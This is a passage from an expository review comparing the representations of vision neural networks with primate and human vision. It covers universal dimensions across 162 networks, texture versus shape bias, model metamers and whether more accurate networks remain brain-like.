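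Chen and Bonner would therefore have got much the same result whether networks and brains share ten dimensions or several hundred. This doesn't prove that they share several hundred, because Gauthaman and colleagues compared people with people, and networks may lack the finer dimensions that people have in common. Chen and Bonner's scores for single dimensions are not biased towards strong ones in the same way, and most were also near zero. But weak dimensions are hard to detect with 872 photographs and noisy scans, and Gauthaman and colleagues found that the weakest ones became much more reliable with more photographs.

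The long tail of weak dimensions also needs careful interpretation. A region at the front of the brain, outside the visual areas, had a much weaker signal that fell off at a similar rate, so this pattern is not specific to vision. The method also counts straight axes, and a curved surface can extend into many of them even if a few numbers describe every point on it. Researchers could count the dimensions that networks and brains share by applying the method of Gauthaman and colleagues to a network and a person, using all of the roughly 10,000 photographs that each volunteer saw.

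### Fifty dimensions for each of 162 networks

Principal components are convenient for counting, but they are often hard to interpret. In image patches, they are waves rather than edges. Mahner and colleagues used a method that tends to produce more recognisable dimensions and applied it to 162 networks. The pictures were 22,248 photographs from the THINGS collection, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. The analysis had four steps:

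1. They ran all the photographs through a network and recorded the activity $z_i$ for each photograph $i$ in the next-to-last layer, just before the network's answer.
2. They converted the distance between every two photographs into a similarity between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance: $$S_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$
3. A program gave each photograph 50 numbers, none of them negative, and adjusted them until they reproduced the similarities as well as possible: $$S_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{50}W_{ik}W_{jk}$$
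4. Another program paired the 50 dimensions of one network with the 50 of another, one to one, in the way that gave the best total match.

In the third step, two photographs are similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. Suppose one photograph has 0.8 for animals and 0.1 for green backgrounds, and the other has 0.9 and 0.2. The animal dimension adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to their similarity, and the green background dimension adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

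Ruling out negative numbers largely determines the axes. Separate fur and wheel units produce the same distances as a rotated mixture of the two, but the mixture gives a dog a value of −0.71 on one axis, which the third step does not allow. The program would therefore find the fur and wheel dimensions in both networks. This makes networks easier to compare, but it also means that a dimension need not correspond to any unit in the network.

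The match between two dimensions is the square of their cosine similarity, corrected with a permutation baseline. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 networks. The 8,100 scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. The maximum in practice is below 1, because the third step gives slightly different dimensions each time it starts from new random numbers. When Mahner and colleagues repeated that step on the same network, the median match was 0.84. The highest universality score is 64 per cent of that. Networks of the same design that start from different random weights would probably match less well, so 0.84 is a generous estimate of the maximum.

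### What the dimensions contain

To interpret the dimensions, Mahner and colleagues selected 1,059 representative ones and showed raters the 64 photographs with the highest values on each. The raters judged whether the photographs shared a kind of object or concept (semantic), an appearance (visual), both or neither. The table gives four examples.

| What the photographs have in common | Raters' label | Universality |
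|---|---|---|
| Prepared food | Semantic | 0.30 |
| Plants and flowers, mostly green | Both | 0.29 |
| Round objects such as dials and wheels | Visual | 0.15 |
| No clear theme | Neither | 0.01 |

The raters found no common property in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent were semantic or both semantic and visual. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of universality.

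The labels are somewhat unreliable, since individual raters agreed with the majority only about 65 per cent of the time, but a check without raters gave the same result. Dimensions that a program could predict better from the names of the objects tended to be more universal (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation was zero when the predictions used simple image statistics such as brightness, colour and edges.

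### Explanations that fail, and two that partly succeed

Mahner and colleagues found that better networks did not have more universal dimensions. A network's average universality had a correlation of −0.04 with its accuracy on ImageNet and 0.08 with its size. This does not refute the Platonic hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that networks converge as they become more capable. The universality score averages over both weak and strong networks, so strong networks could agree especially well with one another and still have ordinary scores.

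Design made no significant difference among 64 networks that had learned to name ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Neither did training on a much larger version of ImageNet. Scores were unusually similar among seven networks of one design that had learned to match pictures with captions from seven different web collections.

Among the 25 networks that shared a design and a set of training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on simple two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise, had the least universal ones. All the groups scored low, with averages from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with 0.196 for the full collection of networks. Their training images showed the insides of buildings, which may be why even the networks that recognised objects scored low.

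Training images also seemed to matter when they differed enough. Four networks with the same design and task scored 0.056 after training on faces, 0.086 on places, and 0.102 and 0.106 on two varied collections of objects. The face collection was more than twice the size of ImageNet, so a shortage of images does not explain the face-trained network's low score.

Mahner and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single factor accounts for universality, but this does not mean that task and images have no effect. Some of their comparisons were also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. For example, the comparison between networks trained with and without captions involved only nine networks. An earlier paper, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), found that a network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched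 human judgements, while its training images and task had a much larger one. The exceptions in the newer study also involve training images and task.

### Untrained networks

Mahner and colleagues analysed untrained versions of 79 network designs, along with raw pixels and pure noise, to check whether the dimensions have to be learned.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
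|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Other trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Untrained networks have hardly any of the dimensions that trained networks share, so those dimensions come from learning. But untrained networks are at least as similar to one another as trained networks are, because random filters respond to the same photographs in similar ways. This similarity is enough to produce a high universality score, so universality alone is not evidence that a dimension is useful or related to objects.

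### Monkey cortex and human judgement

Comparisons with animals and people are a better guide. Two macaques had seen the same 22,248 photographs while electrodes recorded the combined activity of small groups of neurons in IT, the late stage of the visual cortex. Mahner and colleagues used each network's 50 dimensions to predict the activity at 298 recording sites. Networks with more universal dimensions made better predictions. The correlation between universality and prediction accuracy was 0.74, compared with only 0.06 among untrained networks.

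The human data were about 4.6 million choices from an odd-one-out task, in which volunteers saw three objects and picked the one least like the others. More universal networks again predicted the choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. To check that the universal dimensions were responsible, Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted IT activity better, and it predicted 42 per cent of the human choices, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing.

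The difference is consistent but small, and there is plenty of room for improvement. Networks trained further on human similarity judgements predicted 58 per cent of the choices using all their dimensions.

The match could also come mostly from object categories, since people, monkeys and networks may all group dogs with dogs. Mahner and colleagues measured how strongly each network's dimensions followed the categories and controlled for this statistically. The correlation with IT hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.76, while the correlation with human choices fell from 0.76 to 0.58. But this adjustment uses one average per network and does not remove the categories from the dimensions. Universality scores within single categories were close to chance, probably because 12 photographs per category were too few. It is still unknown whether the networks share finer distinctions, such as those between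 one dog and another.

### Whether the dimensions reflect the visual world

Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions may reflect the visual world itself rather than the design of any network. The match with monkey cortex is the best evidence for this. The monkeys had not learned English names for 1,000 categories, so the shared dimensions are unlikely to be merely products of human labels.

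However, universality depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that if a set of networks were all trained to count red pixels, the number of red pixels would be a universal dimension of that set. Most of the 162 networks learned from ImageNet or from photographs on the web, and people tend to photograph food from close up and animals in the middle of the frame. Food could be a useful dimension for a network because of how often people photograph their meals.

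The test photographs have the same bias, since THINGS shows mostly one object at a time. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis with ObjectNet, which shows household objects in cluttered rooms and at odd angles. The ranking of the networks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.81, so the same networks tend to be universal on both sets. This doesn't show that the same dimensions are universal on both. A stronger test would include networks trained on pictures that people did not choose, such as video from cameras worn by animals.

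The further training on human judgements raised universality in eight of nine networks, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average. One possible explanation is that human judgement is close to a structure that all good visual systems approach. But the comparison networks had also learned from photographs taken by people, and often from human labels and captions, so making a network more human-like could simply make it more like them.

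A dimension found in nearly all networks also contributes about as much to a network's representation of which objects are alike as a dimension found in only that network. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the network's table of similarities. The loss was unrelated to universality, with a correlation of 0.01.

### An earlier comparison of one network with people

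The importance of object concepts seems to contradict an earlier result from the same group. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared people with VGG-16, a convolutional network that names objects. They treated the network as a participant in the odd-one-out task. For each set of three photographs, they found the two that produced the most similar activity in the network and counted the third as its choice. They then applied a method that finds a small number of non-negative dimensions, which gave 70 for the network and 68 for people.

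Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while most of the network's were visual or a mixture of the two. Four other networks also had a visual bias. The best pairs of human and network dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but even good matches differed. On a dimension for animals, people consistently gave animals high values, while the network gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh.

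The two results are compatible because the earlier study described all the dimensions of a few networks, whereas the later one looked at which dimensions recur across many. Raters in the later study called only 19 per cent of the dimensions in the next-to-last layer purely semantic, so a network can have mostly visual, mixed or unclear dimensions and still share its few semantic ones with many other networks. A shared dimension can also differ from the human concept. If many networks confuse animals with cages, their animal dimensions will match one another well but match the human dimension less well.

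The earlier study also bears on the claim that fewer than ten dimensions are enough, because 40 of the network's dimensions were needed to account for 95 per cent of the similarity structure that it shared with people. The two counts are not directly comparable, since non-negative dimensions usually apply to only a few kinds of object, whereas a strong principal component can separate thousands of photographs at once. The number of shared dimensions depends on how researchers divide the networks' activity into dimensions as well as on what the networks have in common.

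### Object dimensions and building blocks

Olah's examples of the building blocks of vision were the parts from which a network forms its representation of an image, such as edges and curves, and the weights that connect them. Dimensions such as food and animals, in the next-to-last layer, summarise the result of that process, so they are not building blocks in his sense. Two networks could both group photographs of food while relying on different shapes, colours and textures to recognise it.

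Mahner and colleagues also repeated their analysis at three earlier depths, which bears more directly on the question about building blocks. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the next-to-last layer. The last three columns give universality's correlation with semantic content, the prediction of IT activity and the prediction of human choices.

| Depth | Average universality | Semantic content | Monkey IT | Human choices |
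|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.349 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Networks agree most in the early layers, where raters called only 3 per cent of the dimensions purely semantic. Scores at different depths are not strictly comparable, because each measures agreement with other networks at the same depth. But Kapoor and colleagues also found that agreement declines with depth in convolutional networks. Universality is most strongly linked to the prediction of monkey IT and human choices at a depth of 0.9, where networks agree less than in the early layers.

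Even the early dimensions describe which photographs are alike without identifying the filters a network uses. To connect them with Olah's features, researchers would have to trace a universal dimension back through the weights of several networks and check whether the same edge, curve and texture detectors produce it in each.

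## Texture preference and images that only a network finds alike

Networks that share dimensions for food and animals differ in many other ways, and researchers disagree about what the differences mean. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that all good visual systems approach one best representation, so the remaining differences should be errors without a pattern. Bosch and colleagues call this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, which attributes agreement to shared constraints, predicts that the differences have a pattern because each system adapts to its own needs.

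### Differences between species and between people

The argument starts with the claim that people would need a brain about ten times larger to process the whole view as sharply as the centre of gaze. An animal that has to escape from a predator needs to notice a growing blur quickly, and processing fine detail would only slow it down. A good visual system therefore discards a lot of information, and what it can safely discard depends on how the animal lives.

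Bosch and colleagues point to the variety of visual systems among species. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three. Bogong moths have visual neurons that help them navigate by the stars. Visual systems also differ from person to person. Learning to read creates a brain region for written words, and childhood experience with Pokémon can create one for Pokémon characters.

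Visual areas differ even within one brain. Gauthaman and colleagues found that the dimensions of activity in human visual cortex get steadily weaker with rank, without a cutoff. Chorghay, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, found this pattern in most visual areas but not in certain higher ones. Networks trained without labels also had it, but lost it after further training on a specific task. This suggests that the pattern depends on what a system is for, although the pattern concerns how activity spreads over dimensions, not which features they represent.

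A defender of universality can accept most of this. The Platonic hypothesis is about systems with plenty of data and capacity, so a moth with a tiny brain is not a counterexample. Huh and colleagues also accept that inputs with different information lead to different representations. Someone who has learned to recognise Pokémon has new categories but may build them from the same edges and curves that everyone else uses.

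Bosch and colleagues concede in a footnote that more data and capacity might in theory remove the differences between species, or that one enormous model might contain every animal's Umwelt. They doubt the first, because a bee with a bigger brain would still have a bee's body and needs. If the second happened, they expect that only parts of the model would resemble any one animal. They also suggest that, besides edge detectors, all animals may share a representation of solid obstacles, which an animal can detect by sight, touch or echo. The disagreement is therefore about how common and important universal representations are.

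The defender can also reply more directly that a difference can have a pattern without being useful. If all networks learn from photographs that share a shortcoming, they will all make the same kind of mistake, and better training should remove it. Texture preference is a good test of this because researchers have tried to remove it in several ways.

### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. They then had people and networks sort the images into 16 categories.

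The score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture, and gives the percentage that match the shape.

| Who or what chose | Shape answers (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled images | 81 |

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the architecture in which Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors. A network can evidently have good curve detectors and still classify an object by its texture. So finding the same feature in a network and a brain does not show that both rely on it equally.

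Training on ImageNet does little to make networks use whole shapes, because they can often identify the category from small patches. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without using their arrangement. The correct category was among its top five predictions for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

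To remove this shortcut, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped predict the category. The patch network scored only 10.0 per cent on these images, even after training on them. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images gave 81 per cent shape answers, although its design and task had not changed.

Texture preference is thus a clear example of a shared artefact. All four original networks had it, so someone comparing them in 2018 might have concluded that texture is the natural basis for recognising objects. The comparison could not have revealed the mistake, because all four had learned from ImageNet.

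### Whether the test exaggerated the preference

Later work suggests that the design of the test also affected the original numbers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that style transfer fills the background as well as the object with texture, which gives texture an advantage. The texture also includes pieces of outline and colour. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

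Background texture seems to affect networks' shape scores. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing it raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images did.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. They smoothed away texture, or cut photographs into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall shape, and shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

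| | Texture smoothed | 3 by 3 squares shuffled | 6 by 6 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| CLIP transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, not texture. But the comparison between columns is uneven because, by their own measures, smoothing left about half of the fine texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape information. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. Comparing networks within each column is fairer, and there the newer networks are closer to people. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the improvement between them comes from training.

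Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another problem, which is that a ratio hides how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same shape preference as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. They made separate images of pure shape and pure texture, using categories such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. For each kind of image, they calculated

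$$s=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking for image $i$. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100. Texture preference is then the texture score divided by the sum of both scores.

On this test ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images. But Kim and colleagues selected categories whose shape and texture would be about equally easy to recognise, which makes a result near one half more likely. And because no image contains both cues, the test measures how well a network can use each one, not which one it follows when they indicate different categories. The original test probably exaggerated texture preference, but the new one does not rule it out.

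### Texture preference in newer networks

The preference now varies widely with training. Kim and colleagues found that every version of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 they tested preferred shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models trained to generate images lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks still mostly follow texture on a dataset of small images, but adding language to the training shifts them towards shape.

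*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that the wording of a prompt shifted the preference of models that combine vision and language towards shape or texture. Such a model must represent both cues, so its preference reflects how it answers a question more than which features it has.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, produced one of the largest shifts from texture to shape by imitating human development. They began training with blurred, nearly colourless images without weak contrasts, and gradually improved the images to match human vision from birth to age 25. On the original conflict images, a normally trained ResNet-50 gave 34 per cent shape answers. The version with the strongest early limitations gave 90 per cent, within the human range. A milder version gave 70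 per cent and was slightly more accurate than the normal network on ordinary photographs (65.0 per cent compared with 63.0).

Limiting only contrast raised the share of shape answers to 73 per cent, while limiting only sharpness raised it to 41 per cent. Lu and colleagues also presented the same stages of development in random order, a control missing from the earlier MIT experiment with blurred images. The network then chose shape less often than when the stages came in their natural order, so the order itself has an effect.

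A high score on conflict images does not guarantee that a network recognises whole shapes. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in which the parts of a scene together form the outline of an object, much as clouds can form a face. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images named the hidden shape only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for their own best network. GPT-4o scored 15 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21 per cent, but these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

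The results so far fit the defender's view that texture preference is a fault that better training removes, but another result from Burgert and colleagues fits the Umwelt hypothesis better. They trained the same ResNet-50 design on different kinds of picture and again removed one cue at a time. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Networks for medical images generally depended more on colour, which matters in diagnosing skin and tissue samples. Networks for satellite images depended more on texture, which is a sensible strategy for classifying land rather than a fault, because texture distinguishes fields from housing.

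The defender could answer that each of these networks saw only a narrow range of pictures, and that a network trained on all those pictures would learn to use every cue. In tests by Kim and colleagues, more accurate networks tended to be better at recognising both shape and texture, which offers some support for this. Training one network on everyday, medical and satellite images would show whether it develops one set of features for all three or a separate set for each.

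### How to make a metamer

Preference tests can only find differences that researchers already suspect, while metamers can reveal unexpected ones. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to an observer. For example, a phone screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light. People cannot tell this mixture from pure yellow light because both excite the eye's colour receptors in the same way.

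Metamers exist because every visual system discards information. Suppose one stage of a network passes on only the sum of two detectors' outputs. The pairs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all give 4, so no later stage can distinguish them. Discarding information is useful when the differences don't matter, as when a dog moves slightly to the left. Scientists call such insensitivity to a change an invariance. If a network has the same invariances as people, an image that it cannot distinguish from a photograph of a dog should also look like a dog to people.

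Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with 400 photographs:

1. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded the activity $A$ of one layer.
2. They started a new image from random noise and recorded its activity $A'$ in the same layer.
3. Over 24,000 steps, a program adjusted the pixels of the new image, without changing the network, to reduce the mismatch $$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$
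4. They kept the image only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than chance and the network put both in the same category.
5. They showed the image to people for 0.3 seconds and asked them to choose one of 16 categories.

If an image matches a photograph at one layer, it also matches at every later layer, because each layer receives its input from the one before. It may not match at earlier layers, so an image made to match at a late layer can look very different from the photograph.

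### What people and other networks recognised

Images made from early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people could usually recognise them. Recognition fell steadily with depth and was close to chance (1 in 16, or about 6 per cent) for the last layers, while people recognised nearly 90 per cent of ordinary photographs. Many of the late-layer images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no consistent pattern. This happened in all ten object-recognition networks in the main tests, including five trained on larger collections of images.

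Metamers from networks trained without labels were also hard for people to recognise, so labels are not the cause. Texture preference isn't the cause either, because training on restyled images did not make the metamers any easier to recognise. Making a network's choices more like a person's does not necessarily make its invariances more like a person's.

Adversarial training helped more. In this training, a program looks for tiny changes to each photograph that would make the network misname it, and the network learns to name it correctly anyway. People recognised metamers from these networks much more often, although those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help.

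Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One began with fixed Gabor filters modelled on V1, and the other smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents false patterns like the ripples in some photographs of striped shirts. The two networks resisted tiny adversarial changes equally well, but the smoothing network's metamers were much easier for people to recognise, mainly those from its middle layers. Starting with V1-like edge filters is evidently not enough to give the rest of a network human invariances.

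The most important result for universality came from showing one network's metamers to other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly could not recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were largely the ones that other networks found hard. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. The strange invariances are therefore mostly specific to each network, rather than shared among networks and absent in people.

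### What peculiar invariances mean for universality

This result is compatible with the evidence for shared features. Two networks could both have a detector that responds to photographs of dog snouts, while each detector also responds to its own set of noise patterns. The response to snouts could still be fundamental even if the response to noise could not be, since other networks recognise dogs without responding to the same patterns.

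But the result does mean that comparisons using photographs can overstate how similar two systems are. A network can predict the responses of a monkey's neurons to photographs well and still classify noise as a dog. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found only modest correlations between a network's score for predicting activity in V4 or IT and how recognisable its metamers were, and these correlations were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

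Bosch and colleagues cite the metamer study as evidence that networks differ systematically from people. Its details fit the Anna Karenina scenario at least as well, since each network goes wrong in its own way. Photographs almost never contain these noise patterns, so ordinary training does little to correct how networks respond to them. Defenders of universality can therefore treat these responses as leftover errors. But such accurate networks make so many of these errors that a recognition task must constrain what they learn only loosely.

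If each network discards different information, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. In the earlier example, the sum of two detectors was 4 for both (3, 1) and (2, 2), so it could not distinguish them. If a second network passes on their difference, only (3, 1) has both a sum of 4 and a difference of 2.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with a group of four convolutional networks. Other networks recognised the late images about 42 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent in most earlier experiments. Images that matched four transformers at once remained hard to recognise, so combining networks does not always work. Lukas and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign of what the networks have in common, but the example shows that it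 could also come from their differences, because an image that has to match several different networks has less freedom to depart from the original. They also tested recognition by networks, not people.

The results also depend on how researchers search for images that a network treats as alike. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a different search method. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the resulting images far better than they recognised metamers. Metamers show that some of a network's invariances are strange, but not what share of them are.

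People might have peculiar invariances of their own. Nobody can check, because the search requires complete access to a system's activity, which is impossible for a brain. Feather and colleagues think it unlikely that every recognition system has such invariances to the same degree, because fairly simple changes to training or design reduced them in networks.

### Accuracy and likeness to the brain

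For years, networks became more like brains as they improved, as they should if leftover errors are all that separate the two. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend has reversed. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks predict brain activity, the best predictions of monkey IT improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks predicted IT less well.

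The same reversal appeared in two other comparisons. One used recordings from IT while monkeys looked at different parts of photographs. EVA-02, a 2023 network that names objects more accurately than people do, predicted the recorded responses only about as well as a small network from 2019. The other compared the parts of photographs that people marked as useful for recognising an object with the parts that most affected a network's answer. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, and more accurate networks matched them less well. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the more accurate networks rely more on backgrounds, watermarks and other clues that people mostly ignore.

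There is also evidence that networks become more like people as they improve. Linsley and colleagues themselves cite earlier studies in which networks' choices, and even their mistakes, became more like people's as accuracy rose. Wiblin had suggested this kind of comparison to Olah. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, the CLIP transformer came closest to people. In the study by Raugel and colleagues, the largest and most extensively trained networks best predicted human brain responses.

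These results are hard to compare. Raugel and colleagues changed the size and training data of one family of networks and used human brain recordings, while Linsley and colleagues compared hundreds of networks that differed in many ways at once, mostly using data from monkeys. More data could make one design more like the brain even if the most accurate designs overall are becoming less like it. Testing the networks from both studies on the same recordings would help settle this. For now, the safest conclusion is that accuracy on ImageNet no longer predicts whether a network is a good model of the late stages of primate vision. None of this evidence concerns edge detectors or other early features.

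Modern networks can become more brain-like if they learn more directly from people. When Linsley's group trained networks to base their answers on the parts of photographs that people had marked, the networks predicted responses in IT better. This fits the Umwelt hypothesis, because the training that improved the predictions included what matters to people.

A defender of universality could still argue that the best networks have come closer to the ideal representation than monkeys have, and that IT differs from that ideal. This is possible, but it would make finding a feature in both a network and IT weaker evidence that every good visual system needs that feature.
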